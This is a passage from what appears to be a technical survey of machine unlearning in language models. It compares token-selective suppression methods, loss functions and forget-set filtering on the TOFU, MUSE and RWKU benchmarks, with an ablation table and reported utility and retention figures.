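Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can detect suppression even when the text isn't garbled. MUSE-News has a privacy score that compares how easily an outsider can recognise the suppressed articles in the altered model and in one retrained without them. Zero is ideal. A strongly negative score means that the altered model still gives the articles the high probabilities typical of training text, and a strongly positive one means that it gives them suspiciously low probabilities. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the original model scored −99.8, and both gradient ascent and NPO with a retain loss scored 109.6.

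### Does greater selectivity lower the cost?

Training can make "Richard Bachman" a less likely answer to the question about Stephen King's pseudonym in many ways. The model could forget the fact, forget what "pseudonym" means, or stop answering such questions with a name. Any of these would reduce a loss that penalises the whole answer, but only forgetting the fact would leave the model's answers about other writers' pseudonyms intact.

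The case for selective updates is that avoiding such damage is easier than repairing it. A model's weights are the product of a long and expensive training run, and a short round of training on retain data is unlikely to repair everything that suppression has disturbed. One selective rule permits a weight to change only if the gradients of the suppression loss, $g_S$, and the retain loss, $g_R$, have the same sign. To a first approximation, a step of size $\eta$ on that weight then changes the retain loss by $-\eta\,g_S\,g_R$, which is negative, so the step reduces both losses. A less disruptive update also lets a developer suppress more before the damage becomes unacceptable.

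#### Penalising only the words that carry the fact

Zhou and colleagues had ChatGPT mark the words in each forget answer that convey the private information, such as a city of birth. On the TOFU task of forgetting ten authors, ordinary NPO lowered a Llama 2 model's utility from 0.76 to 0.11, a loss of about 86 per cent. Penalising only the marked words reduced the loss only to 74 per cent.

They also used ordinary training on the unmarked words, to keep the grammar and general vocabulary of the answers, and added a loss that depends on the marked word's logit instead of its probability. NPO can lower a word's probability by raising the logits of other words, which causes squeezing, but raising those logits does not reduce the new loss.

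The earlier case with an unlikely target shows the difference. The target had a probability of 0.01 and its rivals 0.60, 0.30 and 0.09. Lowering only the target's logit by 1 gives the rivals 0.604, 0.302 and 0.091, so all three gain in proportion. A step of gradient ascent had raised the strongest to 0.683 at the expense of the other two. (In a real model, shared weights would still move the other logits somewhat.)

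With both changes, the model kept most of its utility at a similar level of forgetting. But it lost more utility when it had more to forget. Zhou and colleagues report utility above 85 per cent with 2 or 10 authors to forget and 70 per cent with 20. On the much larger MUSE forget sets, the model retained none of the knowledge it should have kept unless they added retain data. With that data, its score on the knowledge to keep in MUSE-News fell from 54.6 to 43.7, but its score on the articles to forget only fell from 63.7 to 54.7.

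#### Learning which words matter

Yüce and colleagues avoid the need for labels. They reason that a word carries the fact if the model can stop producing it without getting worse on the retain set. For any set of words $A$ in the forget answers, they define

$$\kappa(A) = \min_\theta \Big[ R(\theta) - R^* + \sum_{i \in A} \big(\ell_i(\theta) - \ell_{\min}\big) \Big]$$

Here $R(\theta)$ is the retain loss of a model with weights $\theta$, and $R^*$ is its lowest possible value. The forget loss on word $i$ is $\ell_i$, and $\ell_{\min}$ is its floor. So $\kappa(A)$ is the smallest combined amount by which a model can fall short of perfect performance on the retain set and full suppression of the words in $A$.

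They assume that $\kappa$ is at most some small $\varepsilon$ for all the fact-carrying words together, and clearly larger for any single word of ordinary grammar. If $\varepsilon$ is zero, some model suppresses the facts without doing worse on the retain set. This states mathematically the opposite of the argument at the start of this section, but it depends on the assumption, which they accept natural language may satisfy only approximately. The definition also requires a loss with a lower bound, which excludes plain gradient ascent.

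The ATWU method gives each word a weight between 0 and 1, calculated from the model's internal state at that word. Training alternates between adjusting the model and adjusting the rule that sets the weights. In an answer the model is being trained to forget, a word that carries the fact gets a higher learned weight than one that doesn't about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

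An ablation on TOFU with a 1-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model separates the effect of knowing the right words from the effect of the loss. The bounded loss comes from weighted gradient ascent and stops lowering a word's probability once the word is improbable. All versions used retain data.

| Word weights | Loss | Forgetting (%) | Retained knowledge lost (%) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect labels | Gradient ascent | 47.4 | 7.9 | 54.5 |
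| Perfect labels | Bounded | 90.2 | 3.9 | 51.0 |
| None | Bounded | 50.0 | 8.5 | 56.0 |
| Learned | Gradient ascent | 31.0 | 3.8 | 55.5 |
| Learned | Bounded | 61.9 | 3.4 | 52.0 |
| Learned | Bounded, softer for uncertain words | 84.4 | 6.3 | 51.5 |

Perfect labels showing which words to penalise helped plain gradient ascent little, and it did only about as well as the bounded loss did without labels. Combining perfect labels with the bounded loss nearly doubled the forgetting and halved the damage to retained knowledge. Zhou and colleagues likewise found for NPO that choosing the right words isn't enough if the loss function is unsuitable.

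Every version in the table wrote at least as well as the original model on everyday requests, so the ablation can't show whether selectivity protects fluency. The RWKU results of Yüce and colleagues are more informative because text quality did suffer there. Adding learned weights to NPO raised its win rate only from 33.5 to 35.5. Adding them to SimNPO lowered the win rate from 45.5 to 43.5, and adding them to DPO lowered it from 43.0 to 36.0. The balance between forgetting and retained knowledge improved by 6 to 16 points for all three methods. In these single runs, selectivity helped preserve knowledge but did little to improve text quality.

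How much other knowledge a model loses also depends on what it has to forget. With the full method, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights lost 3.5 per cent of the knowledge it was meant to keep when forgetting TOFU's invented authors, while Phi-3 Mini lost 22.7 per cent when forgetting RWKU's famous people. The comparison is loose because the models differ, but facts about famous people are probably connected to many more things the model should keep.

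#### Suppressing only what the model knows

People who ask for information to be deleted can't see what the model has learned, so their requests may include facts it never knew. Kim and colleagues tested this by adding five such facts per author to the forget set in their gradient ascent experiment. After 60 updates, the probability of the answers the model did know in that set was similar with and without the extra facts (0.292 and 0.312). But the probability of correct answers about other authors fell to 0.412 with the extra facts, compared with 0.658 without them.

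The likely reason is that gradient ascent pushes hardest on improbable words, and an answer the model never learned is improbable from the start. Kim and colleagues estimate the harm of each update with a dot product of gradients, much like the G-effect, and their estimate of harm to the retain set was far larger for the unknown facts than for the known ones. But the visible effect was smaller than expected from the probabilities. Word overlap on questions about other authors was 0.609 with the unknown facts and 0.640 without them.

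Their remedy, CONFS, prompts the model for facts about a person, splits the replies into single facts and generates follow-up questions. It then samples five answers to each resulting question and drops any fact that the answers don't consistently contain. They compared the resulting forget set with one made by RWKU's procedure, again using gradient ascent on TOFU. Both sets reduced the probability of the true answers to about the same level, 0.372 with CONFS and 0.385 with RWKU's procedure, but the CONFS set preserved much more of the model's ability to answer other questions. On retain questions, the probability of the correct answer was 0.621 with CONFS and 0.368 with RWKU's procedure, and word overlap was 0.847 against 0.380.

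Even so, the model had not been taught 54 per cent of the facts in the CONFS set, compared with 68 per cent for RWKU's procedure. A narrow forget set also carries the opposite risk of leaving related facts unsuppressed. In the first experiment, the model had also learned five facts about each author that were not in the forget set. Their average probability fell to 0.624, hardly lower than the 0.658 for facts about unrelated authors, so suppressing some facts about an author gave almost no extra protection to the others.
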